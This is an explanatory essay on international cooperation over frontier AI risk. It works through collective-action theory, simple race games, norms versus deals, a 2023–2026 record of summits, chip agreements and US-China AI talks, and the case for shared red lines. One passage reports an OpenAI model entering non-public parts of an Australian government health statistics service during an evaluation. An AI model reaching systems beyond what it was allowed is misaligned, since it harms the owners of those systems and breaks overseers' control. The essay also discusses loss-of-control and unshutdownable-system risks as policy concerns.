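# International cooperation on AI risk: collective action problems, shared norms and transactional deals

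## What a collective action problem is, and how norms and deals try to solve it

International cooperation on AI risk consists of the formal and informal agreements through which governments try to limit the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. The dangers range from terrorists misusing a model to humans losing control of one, and few would be confined to one country. If these dangers are real, every country benefits when dangerous development slows down, but each has a reason to let the others slow down instead.

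Social scientists call this a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines it as a situation in which all would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes it would gain by defecting (not cooperating). The paper is about AI companies, but the definition fits states equally well. Some cooperation on AI is easier because the parties have little to gain by defecting. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) distinguishes races from coordination problems, such as settling on a common technical platform, in which each party's interest mostly matches the group's.

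### Public goods and free riding

The American economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will act together to pursue it. He argued that they often don't, because what they want is a public good, a benefit that nobody can be shut out of. Economists now add that one person's use of a public good must not leave less for others. Since members who contribute nothing still benefit, each has a reason to free ride, or benefit without contributing, and the group ends up with less of the good than all its members want. Olson thought this problem was worse for large groups than small ones. He made an exception for what he called a privileged group, in which some member gains so much from the good that it will contribute even if no one else does.

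*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies this framework to AI. The clearest public good is a lower risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled systems. No one can exclude a country from that benefit, any more than from a stable climate. Much of the knowledge behind safety is a public good too. Once a laboratory publishes a better way to inspect a model's internal workings, others can use it without leaving less for anyone else. The same is true of testing methods and procedures for handling incidents.

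A country can, however, keep its chips, research money and specialists to itself, along with the profits and military uses of a leading model. It can also keep its safety tools secret, and may want to because some of them also make systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap entanglement, and it makes governments wary of sharing even tools that would protect them if others had them. A government that spends money on caution therefore bears the full cost while the whole world shares the benefit, whereas it would keep much of the benefit from spending on speed.

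Global public goods also differ in how many countries have to contribute, and Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts them on this basis, as Anomaly (2009) explains in a book review. One capable country could build a system for deflecting asteroids and protect everybody. Slowing climate change takes the combined effort of many countries, but not of every small one. Eradicating polio takes all of them, since the disease can spread again from a single reservoir of infection. AI safety has features of more than one type. Safety research is a bit like the asteroid system, in that one country can pay for it and all can use the results. Restraint is closer to polio eradication, at least among the handful of countries able to build frontier systems, because one reckless developer is enough to expose everyone. That is why most of the argument over international agreements concerns restraint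 rather than research.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, can each either race to build frontier AI as fast as possible or hold back for the sake of safety. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

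If A expects B to hold back, racing gives A 4 and holding back gives it 3, so A races. If A expects B to race, racing gives A 1 and holding back gives it 0, so A still races. B reasons the same way, and both finish with 1 when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these payoffs in one step of their case against racing, in *Against racing to AGI*, and warn that only the order of the numbers carries much meaning.

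If an accident would hurt the racer too, the payoff from racing alone drops, say from 4 to 2. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds its model on this idea, treating the loss of control over a superintelligent system as a harm to both the developer and its rival.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

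If B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0), but if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (3 against 2). The game is now a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together as long as none of them leaves to chase a hare. It has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), call this structure a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

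Askell and colleagues say a party should cooperate if the expected value of cooperating, given its estimate of the other side, is higher than that of defecting. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's holding back. Holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone can't make holding back the better choice, because holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 1, a difference of 1 even if A is certain that B will keep its word.

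The threshold of one half comes from the particular numbers. If the payoff for racing alone were 2.5, A would need to be two-thirds sure of B, and if it were 3, A would need to be certain. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how bad and how likely the accident is. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. At that risk, a disaster would have to take about 13 points off the racer's payoff, more than three times the prize of 4, to lower the expected payoff by 2. At a risk of 5 percent, the loss would have to be 40 points. Either figure is easy to accept if the disaster is human extinction, but not if it is a bad industrial accident.

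The second table leaves out some of the harm from an accident, which would also hurt a state that held back and would hurt both states if both raced. If the loss is 2 for each state whenever anyone races, the payoffs become 3 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, −1 for racing together and −2 for being left behind. The threshold is still one half, because the difference between A's payoffs from racing and holding back is unchanged for each choice its rival could make. The result changes if two racers are more dangerous than one. If racing alongside a rival is worse than losing to it, a state that would hold back when its rival does should hold back whatever the rival does. Whether real states are anywhere near that point is a question for the formal models of AI races.

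### Diffuse and specific reciprocity

No world government enforces states' promises, so cooperation between them has to depend largely on each state responding to how the others behave. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *Reciprocity in international relations* (*International Organization*, 1986), pointed out that people used "reciprocity" to mean two different things. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between named partners. In diffuse reciprocity, each exchange need not be equal, the partner may be a whole group, and cooperation relies heavily on a sense of obligation. A state that practises diffuse reciprocity behaves well "in the interests of continuing satisfactory overall results for the group" (Keohane, quoted in *How to understand international society differently*).

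A shared norm here means a general standard of conduct that states accept as applying to all of them, whether or not it is law, and it relies on diffuse reciprocity. One example would be a promise by all governments to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A transactional deal is a negotiated exchange of specified concessions, and it relies on specific reciprocity. One state might supply a set number of advanced chips in return for the right to send inspectors to certain data centres. Keohane defined norms as standards, some of which even egoists could follow, so favouring them does not require idealism.

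In the two-state game, a norm mainly raises *p*, because it gives each government a basis for predicting what the others will do and for recognizing a breach. A deal mainly changes the payoffs. A penalty worth 2 on the state that races alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, just as the accident did. People who favor norms and people who favor deals therefore disagree partly about which game states are playing. A norm that people believe in may be enough in a stag hunt, but it is enough in a prisoner's dilemma only if breaking it damages a government's reputation or its position at home enough to change the game.

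Specific reciprocity can also change the payoffs through repetition. Suppose the states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and A holds back until B cheats, then races in every later round. B gains 1 in the round when it first cheats (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). With these payoffs, the threat is enough to deter B if, after each round, the chance of another is greater than one in three. Repetition may work less well for AI than for trade or fishing. Askell and colleagues note that a sudden leap in capability would make the contest more like a game played once, and a rival that has already won has little to fear from retaliation.

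The number of players also matters. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, observe that a trade agreement among many countries is a set of two-player games. Ten members make forty-five pairs, and a country can raise its tariffs against a partner that cheated without raising them against the others. A global public good is a single game that includes every country. A country that stops contributing in order to punish a free rider also punishes all the others, so Barrett and Dannenberg think that such goods depend on diffuse reciprocity. Restraint by two AI powers might therefore survive on tit for tat, while restraint by ten would need diffuse reciprocity. Some scholars doubt that this is possible between rivals. *How to understand international society differently* reports the view of constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape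 state behaviour, that diffuse reciprocity arises only among parties with common norms and values.

Keohane concluded that neither kind is perfect and that institutions can combine them. In world trade, for example, governments negotiated tariffs product by product, and the most-favoured-nation rule then extended each cut to every member. The United States and the Soviet Union also combined them in May 1972, when they signed numerical limits on their missiles and, within days, a statement of basic principles promising mutual restraint. A deal can also contain a norm. For example, a deal over chips and inspections could include a clause against training any model that its developer could not shut down, and governments outside the deal could then adopt that clause.

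### What makes AI a hard case

Much of the difficulty comes from the value of a lead in AI. Advocates of racing fear that the first state to build AI as able as the best humans in every field would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this because a rival could steal the model, sabotage the data centre or follow too closely behind, so they lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3. But governments will act on what they believe a lead is worth, and many officials believe it is worth a lot. AI is also dual-use, so limiting its dangers tends to limit its benefits. For example, a system that helps to design drugs may also help to design weapons.

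Private companies build most AI systems. A government that signs an agreement must still bind firms that are competing with each other. Askell and colleagues point out that these firms can generally move abroad, and that regulation and liability law may be too slow for a technology that changes this fast.

Disagreement about the risk also makes cooperation harder. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so roughly half put it lower. In the two-state game, one optimistic state is enough to prevent cooperation. If A believes racing alone is worth 2 and B believes it is worth 4, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too.

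Compliance is also hard to check. Inspectors can count chips at a port more easily than they can find out what a company is training. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to sustain a slower pace.

People who accept most of this draw four different conclusions. Advocates of shared norms want general standards that apply to every state, and expect reputation and habit to secure much of the compliance. Advocates of bargaining want the leading powers, above all the United States and China, to trade specific concessions that each values. Advocates of clubs want willing states to share benefits such as chips or market access among themselves, and to penalise outsiders until they are better off joining. Sceptics think no real agreement is possible yet, because rivals lack the necessary trust and means of checking compliance.

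## How AI diplomacy shifted between declarations and deals, 2023 to 2026

Governments have tried both norms and deals since they began holding summits on frontier AI in 2023. Until early 2025 they mostly signed joint declarations. Since then the United States, under President Donald Trump, has preferred to negotiate deals, often with access to American chips as its main offer. Other governments have kept drafting norms, sometimes with American participation. No international agreement of either kind has yet required a government to slow or cap frontier AI development.

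### Declarations, November 2023 to February 2025

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together and meet again. The declaration isn't a treaty and sets no limits on its signatories. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, backed a more specific plan for governments to test leading companies' models before release.

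Companies came closest to promising restraint in these years. At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own threshold, and nobody could enforce it. Governments also issued statements in Seoul. Chinese officials attended but did not sign the ministerial statement.

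The United States and China also held their first bilateral government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but issued no joint statement. In Lima on 16 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but they did not define human control or provide any way to verify compliance. The commitment also required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine.

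One text from this period does create legal duties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. It binds only the parties that ratify it, deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and exempts national security, so it has little bearing on a race between states.

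About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected the harder questions of national security.

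The Trump administration did not give up declarations altogether. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration largely about spreading the benefits of AI. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same event, but was evidently willing to endorse a text that committed it to little.

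### Chip agreements, May 2025 to June 2026

The Biden administration had used export controls as well as declarations. From October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen close partners could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China and Russia would have stayed off limits. The rule had the force of law for American exporters, but no foreign government had agreed to it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule.

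Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, negotiating with individual buyers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to sell 18,000 of its best chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, as a first instalment. Two days later the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres and to tighten controls to stop chips leaking to third countries. The press reported that the Emirates would be allowed up to 500,000 top chips a year. These were framework agreements, and the chips still needed export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

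The administration also began charging for access to the Chinese market. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits. In August it let sales resume after Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent. On 8 December he offered similar terms for the much more powerful H200, at 25 percent.

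The Commerce Department turned the H200 offer into a rule in January 2026. Officials would now consider applications to sell chips of that class to China case by case, instead of presuming they would be denied. A seller had to have the chips tested by an independent US laboratory, and could ship at most half as many to China as it sold to American customers. The government collected its 25 percent through a tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

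Critics accused the administration of putting a price on national security. These deals were between the American government and American companies. China was not a party and promised nothing in return. Its regulators discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acknowledged in November 2026 that there was still "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

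Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea in October 2025 did produce a bargain between the two governments. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed to remove its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, and to stop retaliating against American chip manufacturers. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. An export control could now be traded, though the exchange was for mineral supplies and not for safety.

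In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Like the safety summits before it, Pax Silica rests on a declaration, which *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes is nonbinding. Ten more members, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department plans to fund three agreements of between $1 million and $50 million each for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports.

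### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their Beijing summit in May was about trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases through 2028 (prorated for 2026), and better access for American beef and poultry. The two leaders also created a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment to discuss investment problems. The fact sheet has no item on AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, which collected specialists' comments on the summit, the sociologist Junmin Wang judged the summit almost fruitless on science and technology.

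In September, before the Washington summit, Chinese and US negotiators took up AI in their economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The US side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

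The summit ran from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American list, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the Chinese one. The main terms compare as follows.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
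|---|---|---|
| **Talks** | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026 | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| **Tariffs** | Agreed recommendations for better tariff treatment of $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction | An arrangement for a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction |
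| **Coal** | Chinese imports of at least 10 million metric tons from the United States in 2027 and again in 2028 | No mention |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry kept using "AI".

The trade terms are much more specific than the AI terms. The American goods due for better tariff treatment include farm produce, fish, timber and medical devices, and the Chinese goods include small appliances, toys and children's car seats. The coal purchases have a minimum tonnage and a date. The AI clauses commit the two governments to exchange views and open a channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident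 would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to open up to a rival that was behind. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. The two leaders also extended their trade truce by two months, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

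Bessent gave more detail about the Dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Existing controls limited the sale of such chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Chinese government threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

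The meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC about a more specific understanding on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how it would work.

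Bessent's description leaves its scope uncertain. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A drone that picked its own target during a battle would breach the first version but perhaps not the second. The Lima commitment of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it, so each knew what the other had accepted.

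Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. VOA reported that he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI during the same trip. The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to multilateral rules but not to an understanding with the one country he regards as a serious competitor.

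### The Dialogue, the channel and the G20

Both governments had expected an exchange by the end of November, but no report of a formal session of the Dialogue had appeared by 5 December. They could perhaps count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange. In September they had referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests they already counted the negotiators' talks before the Washington summit as the first.

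EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert or what the receiving side should do. In the same article, Christopher LaRoche, who has written on the subject for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

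OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials there would see an intrusion from an American company's systems, and a prompt explanation from the US government might matter a good deal. Nothing published by the US or Chinese government requires such an explanation. So far they plan a notification mechanism "in principle", as The Straits Times put it, but have not settled its scope or how it would work.

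The G20 summit will take place in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time in 2026. The wider gathering seems unlikely to produce much on AI. The American hosts have narrowed the agenda to selected economic priorities and have not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). Stan reports that the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. A more pressing date for Trump and Xi may be 10 January 2027, when their trade truce expires.

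### Norm-making without American leadership

While the two largest AI powers bargained, the United Nations built its first AI institutions that looked permanent. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Global Dialogue, in which all 193 member states are entitled to a seat, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part only at working level.

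Neither body can bind anyone. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. In its preparatory consultations, governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with little AI industry of its own may care more about access to AI than about restraint by others. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent.

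China has meanwhile promoted its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. The agreement is more formal than a summit declaration, but Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is very different from regulating AI. The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, did less. Its leaders met AI executives in Évian, France, in June 2026 and called for safer AI for children. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's voluntary scheme for AI developers, in their statements, even though G7 countries had updated its reporting framework the month before.

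On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, although the alerts would partly overlap with the channel those two governments are building.

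Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even so, the process is the most likely route in the current record to a detailed multilateral rule on military AI, and it overlaps with the unwritten understanding Bessent had announced the day before.

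Two days later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The appeal is not binding, and the American position in Shenzhen four days earlier gives little reason to expect that Washington will take it up.

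### How far "from norms to deals" fits

The phrase describes American policy since May 2025 fairly well. The administration replaced a worldwide rule on chips with negotiated sales, and its summits with China led to agreed tonnages and dollar amounts, whereas earlier summits had led to statements of principle. The phrase describes other governments' policies poorly. China signed the Paris statement, supported UN discussions and founded an organisation while it bargained with Trump, and France hosted one declaration and then sponsored another.

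Even in the American case, the deals mostly exchange chips, aircraft, coal, minerals, investment and tariff cuts, and have little to do with AI risk. No government accepted a limit on its own AI development in return for a concession in these deals. The Dialogue, the incident channel and the understanding on military decisions do concern risk, but they are hardly transactional, because neither side specified what it would give for what it received. They look more like norms between two states, which the leaders happened to discuss at the same meetings as trade.

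Neither government's published list of the September package makes one item depend on another, but the AI and trade terms may still have been linked. Perhaps China accepted talks on AI in return for tariff relief, or the United States offered them to sell coal. The events of November count somewhat against such a link. If China had made the AI commitments in exchange for access to chips, it would have had a reason to withdraw them when the United States cut that access on 16 November. Xi instead called for more coordination on AI safety three days later. This is weak evidence, though, because commitments this vague are easy to keep.

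Since 2024, the United States has changed whom it negotiates with on AI more clearly than it has changed its methods. At Bletchley it helped write texts for nearly thirty countries. It now prefers to settle questions of AI risk with China alone and questions of supply with partners it selects. Under both presidents, however, the measures with the most legal force have been American export controls, which are neither shared norms nor deals. Biden's limits on chip sales and Trump's rules on remote access bind companies whether or not any other government agrees.

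## The case for shared norms

Advocates of shared norms expect the leading powers to keep bargaining over AI, but they think norms should come first. Two governments that want to trade promises about dangerous AI must first agree to some extent on what is dangerous, and advocates think such a standard works best when every state has accepted it. In a deal, each side takes the other's aims as given and offers something in return for a change in behaviour. Advocates hope that a norm, once it takes hold, will also change what governments are willing to consider.

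### How a norm changes conduct

The best-known account of this process is the norm life cycle, which Finnemore and Sikkink set out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). It begins with "norm entrepreneurs", who try to persuade governments that something everyone tolerates is unacceptable. For example, the Swiss businessman Henry Dunant saw thousands of wounded soldiers lying without care after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for a rule protecting the wounded and those who treat them. Twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Early adopters like these often have domestic political reasons for accepting a norm.

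If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and others follow quickly, in what Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. They thought this rarely happened before a third of all states had adopted it. It also depended on which states had, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without certain critical states. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. During a cascade, governments join even without domestic pressure, because they want other governments to think them respectable.

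The last stage is internalisation, when lawyers, soldiers and civil servants learn the rule in training and follow it by habit. For example, defence ministries no longer consider whether selling prisoners of war into slavery would be profitable.

Many norms never get that far, and the theory is easy to misuse. *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reading notes on adambrown.info, criticizes the article as tautological. If the only evidence for a norm is that states behave as it requires, the norm can't explain their behaviour. To avoid this problem, a researcher needs separate evidence of the norm. For nuclear weapons, such evidence includes records of what officials told each other in private when they were tempted to break the rule.

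### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though early American practice gave little reason to expect this. President Eisenhower authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* Over time, governments came to see nuclear weapons as fundamentally different from other weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that a moral prohibition had developed against using them, and that deterrence alone could not explain why they had not been used.

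Tannenwald compared four wars in which American leaders considered using nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945 there was no taboo, and the United States used them. By the Korean War there was one, and some leaders resented it. Minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 show Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that the taboo would have to be destroyed. By 1991 officials largely took non-use for granted. This sequence resembles the life cycle. The 1953 minutes also help answer the charge of tautology, because leaders would be unlikely to complain about the taboo if they didn't feel constrained by it.

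The usual objection is that deterrence explains non-use equally well. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Cold War leaders held back because a nuclear strike would clearly have brought nuclear retaliation, and it warns that leaders could still break the taboo. Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint between Washington and Moscow, but less of the restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. North Korea and North Vietnam at least had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union, but Iraq in 1991 had nobody to retaliate on its behalf. Deterrence also fails to explain why Argentina felt able to seize the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

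A better rival explanation is that nuclear weapons were not much use on those battlefields. Colin Powell, the top American military officer in 1991, later wrote that he had commissioned a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, which showed that destroying a single dispersed armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Survey experiments by Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) also suggest that usefulness matters, at least to the American public, whose support for a nuclear strike rose sharply when it was expected to work better than a conventional one. The taboo was probably one of several causes of restraint, and nobody can say how large a part it played.

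Even if the nuclear taboo had a large effect, it restrained only the use of nuclear weapons. While it was growing, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. A norm against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, or choose which people to kill, would resemble the taboo fairly closely. A norm against training a model that is too dangerous would be more like a norm against building bombs, and a training run is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

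### Why a selfish state might comply

Norms can also work among governments that care only about themselves. In a stag hunt, each state wants to hold back if it expects the other to, so the two need a limit that is obvious to both. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), observed that enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and when. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is similarly simple, whereas a cap on model capability would require governments to negotiate a number and a way to measure it.

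A written norm also defines in advance what counts as a violation. Bessent described the American and Chinese understanding on military AI in two different ways, so either side could do something the other considers cheating and sincerely deny that it cheated.

Concern for reputation can also give a state reason to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state scores 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. Suppose a state that races while its rival holds back loses *c* points because other governments stop trusting it. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected score is (4 − *c*)*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing and 3*p* for holding back. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/*c*. A state has to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will hold back if the penalty is 1.25, and more than 50 percent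 sure if the penalty is 2.

A norm can raise both *p* and *c*, so neither effect has to be enough on its own. But a penalty of 1 or less achieves nothing, however much the two states trust each other. If a government values racing alone at 6 instead of 4, the penalty has to be 2 points larger to have the same effect. Advocates of norms have to hope that governments don't value a lead in AI too highly, or that they can be persuaded to value it less.

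Finally, people can cite a norm when their own government breaches it. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 largely to win acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. Within a year, dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to document Soviet breaches of the Act's human rights provisions. The authorities jailed many of them, so such pressure can be slow, and it works better where people are free to protest.

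AI companies have had similar disputes. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the company refused to lift those limits. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their firms to keep the same limits, according to the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for international prohibitions. If the United States had accepted those limits internationally, the employees could have accused the government of breaking its promise.

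### Who is asking for norms on AI

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the red lines campaign, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award in computing. The signatories also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

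The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives examples of possible red lines without endorsing a particular list. They include a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and a ban on developing systems that nobody could shut down immediately if humans lost control of them. The organisers argue that even rivals can agree on red lines because these are the lowest common denominator. As well as relying on reputation, they propose a treaty, national laws to license advanced systems, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

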